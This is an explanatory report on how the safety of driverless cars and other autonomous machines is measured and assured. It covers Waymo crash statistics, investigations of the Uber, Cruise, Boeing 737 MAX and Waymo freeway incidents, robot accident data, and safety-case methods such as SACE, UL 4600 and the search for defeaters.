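In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, vehicles driven by people were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle separately. At this rate, human drivers would have had six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

Even six may be too high, because crashes at low speeds are rarely fatal and nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles would give three deaths over the same distance, although that rate counts people instead of vehicles and includes freeways.

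Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At least two fatal crashes have involved its driverless cars. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists one in San Francisco in January 2025, involving an unoccupied Waymo.

The other happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that a second car then ran over and killed the rider, and that its driver fled. The taxi was empty. The death counts against Waymo under the rule that ignores fault, as it would against a human driver in the same position.

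If human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes, an equally safe fleet would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. If the expected number were three, this would happen 42% of the time. The record on deaths is therefore encouraging but doesn't establish that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths.

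With exactly two fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 286 million miles of driving to support the claim that its fatal crash rate is no higher than the human benchmark of 2.2 per 100 million miles. With three, it would need about 352 million. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed the first distance in July and the second in November, though any further fatal crash would increase the miles needed. Halving the benchmark would double both distances.

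### Other companies

Waymo's result is weak evidence of how safe other operators are. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably calculate the other companies' crash rates.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared about one million driverless miles by Waymo in San Francisco with 750,000 by Cruise, which General Motors owned. Cruise had the higher crash rate, and its crashes tended to be worse. Counting supervised and driverless cars together, Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

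Tesla's record appears to be worse than that of human drivers. A February 2026 Fortune article, which Sataua links to, put its robotaxis at four to eight times worse. Such estimates are rough because there is no published Tesla mileage comparable to Waymo's, but they don't support applying Waymo's 82% figure to Tesla. Amazon's Zoox had ten police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data, but it is unclear whether that is a good or bad record without knowing its mileage.

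*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) includes every company by comparing the kinds of crashes the cars have rather than how often they crash, so it needs no mileage data. Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written accounts and compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang repeated the comparison under several definitions of a reportable crash to avoid relying on one.

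Two differences remained under all of them. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving only one vehicle was at most 56% as large. In rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was about one to seven, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could be anywhere from zero to almost one to two.

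The other companies' cars may therefore, like Waymo's, usually be the ones in front in rear-end crashes. But these figures are proportions, and a company could have the same mix of crashes as Waymo while its cars crash ten times as often.

### Who supplies the data

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies it helped to conduct. Waymo replies that federal law requires it to report its crashes, that NHTSA can act if the reports are inconsistent, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Hiding an injury crash would also be difficult because another driver, the police or a hospital may have a record of it. The IIHS study is useful support because its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count.

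Even that study relied on the mileage Waymo reports, though a modest error in that figure would matter little. If the company had driven only half that distance, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 64%.

The descriptions of crashes are more vulnerable to bias because the operators write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. When Jang used a language model to classify the companies' written accounts of those crashes, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result. IIHS relied on the written accounts to decide who struck whom, so its findings on that point deserve more caution than its overall crash rate. Its researchers want NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage and describe damage in a standard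 way.

### Empty taxis

Driverless taxis are often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty taxi, and 25 of those caused only property damage. Of the 33 crashes with an occupied taxi, 18 caused only property damage. Jang estimates that, across all operators, empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injure somebody.

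Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did. This shows that the cars have fewer violent collisions, not just fewer people inside to injure. Having fewer people in danger is also a benefit, but some of it is lost if taxis add traffic by driving empty between passengers. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, a taxi could drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. That margin doesn't apply when a taxi ride replaces a walk or a bus journey.

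### New software and new cities

Reimer's objection that the software keeps changing is harder to answer. Waymo combines data from all its software versions because dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. The overall results have been steady, and Waymo's figures through December 2025, covering 170.7 million miles, also showed 82% fewer injury crashes.

The difference between the totals published for March and June 2026 gives a rough check on recent software alone. Between those dates, Waymo's cars had about 28 injury crashes, roughly 83% fewer than the 162 or so expected from human drivers. Waymo added no serious crashes to its count, while human drivers would have had about eight. Waymo's count may change, because the company leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

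This is decent evidence that the software in use that spring was no worse than its predecessors at avoiding ordinary injuries, but such evidence can't quickly reveal a rare danger. The fleet has about three injury crashes a week, so a doubling of that rate would become apparent within a month or two. Serious crashes have happened about once in 90 million miles, or once every five months at the current pace. If an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, a year of driving might not reveal it.

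Critics also object that the taxis drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Results from Atlanta partly address this. In its first 5.4 million miles there, the fleet had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and by June the reduction was 87% over 8.6 million miles. Flannagan thinks the consistency between cities supports the conclusions. But all five areas have little snow. The comparison also excludes freeways, so safety there needs separate evidence, and California has since barred the driverless cars from them.

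### Remote staff

Waymo's cars can request help from a person in confusing situations. The company says that these remote assistants supply information about the car's surroundings, and that an outside audit found the programme in line with industry practice. Reimer nonetheless prefers to call the cars "highly automated". The federal crash data don't distinguish between a person who advises a car and one who steers it remotely, and Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to separate the two.

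A car can be trusted to drive itself even if remote staff occasionally advise it. Their advice usually comes too slowly to prevent an imminent collision, so it probably doesn't explain most of the reduction in crashes. But it may keep cars out of situations that would later become dangerous. The safety record is therefore evidence about the cars and the staff together, and a company that cut its remote staff or let its fleet grow too large for them would need new evidence that its cars were safe.

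## What accident investigations show

Crash rates measure how often a fleet fails. To prevent further failures, engineers also need to know which safeguard should have stopped a crash. Investigators can often work this out from logs, video and company records.

### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

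The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. Firm braking would have stopped it in about 28 metres. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

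Uber's software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms kept making its cars brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow the car gently, which it did 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. By a rough calculation, full braking from the moment of detection would have reduced that to under 20.

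The designers of the F-16's ground collision system faced the same problem of needless interventions. They solved it by making the system intervene as late as possible but with full force. Uber relied on the person at the wheel to respond to the emergency. The company had also disconnected the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own computer was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17.

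The Uber operator was streaming a television programme on a phone. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one five months earlier. It recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the footage.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. This ranking is debatable because experiments had shown since the 1990s that people stop checking a machine that rarely fails, so Uber's safety argument was weak before the operator picked up a phone. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) mentions a similar case at Waymo, where a minivan crashed that June after its driver fell asleep and accidentally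 switched off the self-driving software.

Uber later replayed the crash with revised software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. This shows that the fault could be fixed. It is weaker evidence that the software would detect other unusual pedestrians in time, because the engineers knew what this test contained.

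### Cruise's car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent handled the technical part. Their report (2024) found that the taxi had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a minor side collision. That rule is sensible in most crashes, since a stationary car is an obstacle, but it depended on the car correctly identifying what it had hit. The car had lost track of the woman, although her legs remained visible to one of its cameras. Exponent thought an attentive human driver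 would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond to a collision. In its recall filing, the company estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, ruling out such a danger even at the higher rate would take at least 30 million miles without such a crash. Cruise had driven only a few million miles without a human driver, so its road testing was unlikely to reveal the danger unless someone had thought of a person being under the car and tested for it.

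California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly for the taxi's behaviour and partly for misrepresenting the safety of the cars. When staff met regulators the day after the crash, they played a video of it but did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. A poor internet connection may have stopped some officials from seeing the whole video. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no plan to deceive anyone.

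The month before the crash, Cruise had published figures showing 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. Because the company then left the worst part of the crash out of its account, outsiders have less reason to trust the mileage and crash descriptions behind such figures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Pilots were flying both aircraft, but automated software called MCAS kept overriding them. It tilted the stabiliser (the small horizontal wing at the tail) to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. MCAS used only one sensor to measure the angle, although the aircraft had two.

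On the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air, that sensor read 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept pulling it back up, then handed control to the first officer, who didn't correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Indonesia's investigators traced the false reading to a miscalibrated replacement sensor.

Boeing's safety assessment rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a grade that allows a single fault to cause the failure. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, the fail-safe rule would have forbidden a design that depended on one sensor. Boeing kept the rating after quadrupling how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in a single activation.

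The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds, as they would any other stabiliser fault. In a review of Boeing's assumptions, the NTSB (2019) pointed out that the company's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in service. In the accidents, the false reading also set off stall warnings and speed and altitude alerts, so the crews had several apparent emergencies to sort out at once. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had learned nothing about it in training. A US House committee (2020) found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

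The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault on the same aircraft. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. Pilots could therefore recover from the fault, as Boeing had assumed, but not reliably enough to make up for the system's reliance on a single sensor.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. These are ordinary precautions in aviation, but the first safety assessment hadn't required any of them.

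### Waymo on the freeway

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, lists six Waymo cars in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, that drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had countermeasures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane and into an active construction area. Waymo concluded that the software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

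Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, which it called voluntary, according to Quartz (2026), and decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. All 3,871 cars had the update by 29 June.

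Sataua puts the gradual return of freeway trips in late July, but Waymo's filing gives 25 June. The filing is dated 2 July, so it can't refer to a return that began in late July.

Waymo cars began driving into closed lanes again in the autumn. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the two incidents that led to the ban. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Highway 280 during a traffic break, when police slow the traffic behind them.

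California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) and announced the ban on 17 November. It did so mainly because the cars had kept entering construction zones where people were working, even after Waymo's corrective actions. The order stands until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

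Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips elsewhere too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning intersections where a person directs traffic. Each covers 4,488 cars, according to Rivers. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report based on NHTSA's notice, gives the same number for the second recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites one report that gives 3,871, but that is the size of the June recall and was probably copied from there.

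Nobody reported a collision or injury in the closed lanes, but the other recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The defect is that a car that has correctly stopped for a hand signal may start moving again. Waymo had fixed this by 6 November, but the freeway recall still had no permanent remedy.

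An earlier recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a similar error, in which cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The two faults may have different causes in the software, but in both cases the car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped.

### Deaths in factories and harm in surgery

Investigations of single accidents are less common in factories and hospitals, so researchers mostly study groups of cases from official records. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths, and in 78% the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Many of the deaths happened during maintenance.

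A fence protects workers only if nobody is inside it while the robot can move. Maintenance staff have to go inside, sometimes with the power on to find a fault. They then rely on a procedure for locking the machine off or limiting its speed, which a person can skip or get wrong.

Sanders and colleagues (2024) searched the severe-injury reports that American employers must file and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022, which caused 93 injuries. Most injuries from stationary robots were finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while most from mobile robots were fractures of the legs and feet.

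Neither study can measure the risk per hour of work near a robot, because nobody records those hours. Layne found the deaths by searching for keywords, which would miss a case if the person filling in the form wrote "automated machine". Nearly all the robots repeated programmed movements, so the counts also provide little evidence about machines that choose their own movements. A death in South Korea in November 2023 may be more relevant to those machines. A robot that lifted boxes of peppers crushed a man who was inspecting it, and early news reports suggested that it had misidentified him as a box.

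For surgery, the largest study is *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), which examined 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. The reports described 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. In 14.7% of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument had fallen into the patient, and in 8.6% an instrument had moved or operated when it shouldn't have. From 2007, reports of death or injury held fairly steady at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

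Deaths reported to the FDA are not a reliable measure of the risk of robotic surgery. A report doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm, and some of those patients would have died in any operation. Hospitals and manufacturers also fail to report many events. Cooper and colleagues (2013) compared the FDA's database with court records and news stories and found cases that had been reported to the agency incorrectly or not at all. Missing reports lead to underestimates of the risk and deaths the robot didn't cause lead to overestimates, but there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

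These surgical robots moved only as a surgeon directed, so the reports are useful to designers of autonomous robots mainly as a list of mechanical faults. An instrument that breaks under a surgeon's control can also break under software control. Today, when a piece breaks off, a surgeon notices that it is missing and retrieves it.

### Which assumption failed

| Failed assumption | What people relied on | Cases |
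|---|---|---|
| Perception | The machine knows what is around it | Uber's software kept relabelling a pedestrian. Cruise's inferred a side impact. Waymo's missed closure signs. |
| Specification | The rules lead to safe actions | Uber's car waited a second before braking. Cruise's pulled over with a person underneath. Boeing rated a catastrophic failure as major. |
| Operating domain | The machine and the people near it stay within the planned conditions | Waymo's cars entered closed lanes. Maintenance workers were inside the fence when a robot moved. |
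| Human backup | Somebody will notice and respond in time | Uber's operator was looking at a phone. The Lion Air crew faced a fault that nobody had described to them. A later warning to airlines didn't save the Ethiopian flight. |
| Organisation | The company finds its own weaknesses and discloses them | Uber rarely checked on its operators. Cruise didn't mention the dragging. |

The Uber crash appears in four of the five rows. The car could have stopped if the software had tracked Herzberg properly, if it had braked without the delay, or if the operator had been watching the road. An engineer who treated these safeguards as independent would have calculated a very low risk. But Uber had weakened several of them for related reasons. It held back the braking because it expected the operator to act, and it didn't make sure the operator would.

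Hardware faults matter less in these accidents than traditional safety engineering would suggest. A bad sensor started the Lion Air accident and broken instruments injured surgical patients, but nothing had broken in the Uber, Cruise or Waymo cars. Failure rates for brakes and sensors would not have predicted any of the car incidents.

Some errors fit more than one row. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars on faster roads that might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. The fault was in the car's response, since it had detected the water, but deep water was also a condition it should have avoided. The classification affects whether a company changes the car's response or keeps its cars away from floods.

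### Stopping a system with a good average record

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that comparison leaves out freeways. This makes the lower crash rate easier to reconcile with California's decision to take the cars off its freeways.

The number of near misses also matters. Waymo's filings list at least 13 entries into construction zones from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 more from 1 October to 9 November. The two periods are almost equally long, so the June update didn't obviously solve the problem. It may have reduced the rate per mile if the cars drove much more on freeways in the autumn, but Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage. At the autumn rate, the fleet would enter construction zones about 100 times a year. If one entry in 100 ended with a car hitting somebody, there would be about one such collision a year, and a regulator who relied on crash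 statistics would act only after somebody had been hit.

These events also came in groups, as common-cause failures tend to. At least 18 of the 24 happened on four days, when several cars made the same kind of mistake.

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. It warned airlines about false sensor readings and reminded pilots how to switch off the stabiliser's motor, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In the second crash, the Ethiopian crew switched off the motor but were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser by hand, and 157 people died. Grounding the fleet earlier would have cost airlines a great deal of money but caused few deaths, because passengers would have flown on other aircraft.

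Someone who can't take a driverless taxi on the freeway may ride with a human driver instead, which is more dangerous. Crashes in American road-work zones kill roughly 900 people a year, nearly all of them in crashes between human-driven vehicles, yet human drivers are still allowed on freeways. If regulators hold machines to a standard that people don't meet, passengers who would have been safer in a machine face more risk. Reimer thinks passengers are wrong to expect perfection from driverless cars, although he also told Sataua that the technology has to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

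The strength of this argument depends on the number of miles driven. Suppose a tenth of Waymo's 4 million weekly miles were on freeways. At the national death rate, human drivers would kill about one person every four years over that distance, so a perfect car would save only that one life. Freeways are safer than the average road, so the true figure is probably lower. On the same assumption, the 24 entries come to roughly one per 400,000 freeway miles, which is more than most people drive in a lifetime. Nobody seems to know how often human drivers make the same mistake, so Waymo may be no worse than they are.

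The balance would change if driverless cars became common. If they covered a tenth of all American miles and had half the human death rate, stopping all of them would lead to about 35 more deaths a week. A regulator would then need a strong reason to stop the whole fleet, and would do better to restrict the cars only in the conditions where they fail.

Waymo took steps in June to identify planned closures and keep its cars out of them, but three cars still drove into the one near Burlingame. A narrower restriction by California in November, which only kept the cars away from planned closures, might therefore not have worked.

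## Safety cases and checks after deployment

A developer seeking approval for an autonomous machine usually has several kinds of evidence that can't simply be added together. A proof covers a model, a monitor test covers one safeguard, and a statistical bound covers the test conditions. A safety case combines them into one argument that the machine is safe enough for a stated use. The UN's new rules require a safety case for driverless vehicles, and operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades.

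### A robot crossing the road

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) build a case from claims, evidence and argument. Claims are statements about the machine, its development or its surroundings. Evidence is the observations, measurements and experiments that support particular claims. The argument leads step by step from the evidence, through smaller claims, to the top claim.

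In this example, which uses invented numbers, a delivery robot crosses a street six metres wide. The robot is a metre long and moves at 1.4 metres per second, so it needs five seconds to clear the road. It sets off only if its main detector, a neural network that processes camera images, finds no vehicle within 100 metres. A separate monitor with its own radar can hold the robot at the kerb. The top claim is that when a vehicle is approaching, the robot enters the vehicle's path at most once in a million crossings.

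| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If no vehicle is within 100 metres and none exceeds 40 miles per hour, the robot clears the road in time | Mathematical proof |
| Vehicles on this street stay below 40 miles per hour | Speed survey |
| The main detector misses an approaching vehicle at most once in 10,000 times | 30,000 recorded approaches without a miss |
| The monitor fails to hold the robot back at most once in 100 times | 300 staged approaches, with the main detector switched off, without a failure |
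| The detector and the monitor fail independently | None |

In the proof, a vehicle travelling at 40 miles per hour needs 5.6 seconds to cover 100 metres, which leaves the robot 0.6 seconds to get up to speed. The two failure rates come from the zero-failure rule, and multiplying them gives one in a million. Each rate has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both are right could be as low as 90%.

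The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and nothing supports that claim. A parked van can hide a car from both the camera and the radar. If the monitor failed whenever the detector did, the robot could enter a vehicle's path once in 10,000 crossings, 100 times the claimed rate. The 300 staged approaches don't show whether the failures are independent, because they measure the monitor's general performance rather than its performance when the detector has missed something. At one miss in 10,000, the developer would need about three million approaches to collect 300 misses. Staging approaches from behind parked vans would be much cheaper, but it would test only a shared weakness that somebody had already thought of.

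### The York guidance

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such a case while developing the machine. The University of York group published version 1.1 in July 2026, mainly to revise the last of the guidance's eight stages. Each stage ends with a reusable argument pattern, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence.

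In stage 1, developers define what the machine does by itself and where it does so. The level of detail matters because a description that mentions walls but not their material may overlook glass walls, which some sensors can't detect.

In Stage 2, developers search for hazardous scenarios. For each decision, they compare the real situation with the machine's assessment of it and consider every option the machine has. Setting off is dangerous if a car is coming but the robot has classified the road as empty. Waiting because it has wrongly detected a car is harmless unless the robot blocks the pavement.

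Stage 3 turns these scenarios into safety requirements for the whole machine. Developers may also define a reduced operating domain for use after a fault. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors could take its passengers to a safe place at low speed.

In stage 4, developers divide the requirements among the machine's parts. The robot's detector has to find vehicles at 100 metres, and its motor has to maintain 1.4 metres per second. Developers must explain why meeting these detailed requirements would also meet the original one. This is difficult because part of the original requirement's meaning usually stays unwritten.

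Stage 5 covers the design, including backups and monitors. Somebody who didn't work on the design has to review it, and for a high-risk machine the reviewer may have to come from another organisation.

A design can meet every requirement and still introduce new dangers, so engineers look for these in stage 6. They work through prompts such as "part of", which covers a detector that finds only part of an object, and "erroneous but credible", which covers wrong information that looks right.

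Stage 7 deals with machines that leave their approved domain. A farm robot approved for rain but not snow has to detect when sleet has become snow. A car that can't measure rainfall precisely might treat its wipers switching to rapid as the limit. If a person is meant to take over, developers have to allow enough time. Hawkins and colleagues cite around 35 seconds for a driver to steer steadily again.

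In stage 8, verification, developers choose tests, proofs or both, and justify the choice. For tests, they have to show that the cases cover the operating domain and that the test conditions resemble real use. For proofs, they have to show that the model resembles the real machine and that the proven property captures the original requirement.

AMLAS, the York group's companion guidance for learned components, traces a safety requirement on one component through data collection, training, testing and installation. For the robot's detector, developers would have to show that the training images include motorcycles, dusk and half-hidden cars, and that the test images were kept separate. This evidence makes the measured error rate more believable.

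SACE assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, and its activities end when the machine enters service.

### UL 4600 and the remaining gaps

UL 4600, an American standard, also requires a safety case for machines that operate without human supervision. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers the whole life of a vehicle, including maintenance and its interactions with people who aren't operating it. SACE sets out the steps for building a safety case, whereas UL 4600 specifies the topics the case must address. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), included long lists of prompts for cars. A team could build its case with SACE and then use those prompts to look for omissions.

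According to UL, the standard defines no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. Like the UN rules, it therefore leaves a regulator to judge whether a company's target is strict enough.

A safety case for a learned system is weaker than one for conventional equipment, even when it follows both documents. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse what causes uncertainty in safety arguments for learned systems and the gaps that result. They propose combining several extensions of conventional methods in one framework, which they say "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

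Engineers can state exactly what the delivery robot's brakes must do, they know how brakes fail, and they can get failure data from thousands of identical parts. The robot's detector, like other learned components, lacks a full specification and can fail in ways that nobody can list in advance. More test miles alone won't remove all these uncertainties, because they weaken different parts of the safety argument.

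### Looking for reasons to doubt

People who write a safety case want it to succeed, and they may give too much weight to evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Bloomfield and Rushby, therefore proposes an active search for defeaters, which are reasons why part of a case may be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types, and the robot's case is open to all of them:

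- A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim may be false. If a wheel jams halfway across, the robot won't clear the road in time.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The 30,000 recorded approaches may all come from dry days.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. Multiplying the two failure rates is wrong if a parked van blocks both sensors.

Evidence from simulation is especially easy to undermine. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, but experiments then showed the limits of the physical hardware.

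*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out how to handle a doubt about a safety case. Until the doubt is resolved, the claim it concerns counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that one, including the top-level claim. If the doubt proves correct, the developers have to change the case, and perhaps the machine, or explicitly accept the flaw as a risk too small to matter. If the doubt proves mistaken, they record why, so that later reviewers with the same worry can see the answer. For the jammed wheel, they might add a second motor and then look for doubts about that fix.

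The search can stop when the developers are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call this standard very demanding. It is especially hard to meet for a learned detector, because they also ask for a near-complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They propose making the safety case depend on the detector as little as possible.

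### The Nimrod inquiry

The main criticism of safety cases is that developers who write them tend to confirm what they set out to show. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, the report of a government-commissioned inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. According to longer extracts in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, it failed because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was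 "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but the aircraft changed during that time. Engineers added in-flight refuelling in 1982, and the fire broke out soon after XV230 had refuelled in the air. The inquiry also found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The safety case was therefore incomplete under the rule that an open doubt leaves the top claim unsupported.

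In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" and listed its symptoms, including excessive length, obscure language, outsourcing and too little input from the people who operate the equipment. His inquiry had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably so that authors would start from what could go wrong. *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) finds similar problems in Britain's Ajax armoured vehicle programme, including suppressed feedback and assurance detached from its context.

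An independent assessor is one remedy, but the assessor needs time, access to the evidence and no reason to fear losing the client. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and the inquiry found that it had approved the work without checking it properly. Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors normally review a case instead of rebuilding it, though they can commission their own analyses. These are useful because a developer's evidence may be accurate but selective. An assessor who tested the robot with new recordings could find a weakness that the developer's 30,000 recordings had not revealed.

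Publishing a safety case lets many more people look for defeaters. Aurora, an American driverless-truck company, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. An outline lets outsiders check the reasoning, but they need the evidence to judge whether the claims are true. Companies have good reason to withhold evidence that could help competitors or hackers, but a regulator can read it in confidence.

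Developers can also state how confident they are. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one method, which is to report the number of identified doubts they have resolved, such as nine out of ten. This is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how much confidence each answer adds. In the robot's case, the tenth doubt could be the one about independence, which changes the risk a hundredfold. Developers can instead give a probability for each claim, but small doubts add up. If a case rests on ten claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they aren't. Most of those 95% figures would also be expert judgements. They are still useful for comparing the claims and finding the weakest, even if the final percentage deserves little trust.

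### Monitoring after approval

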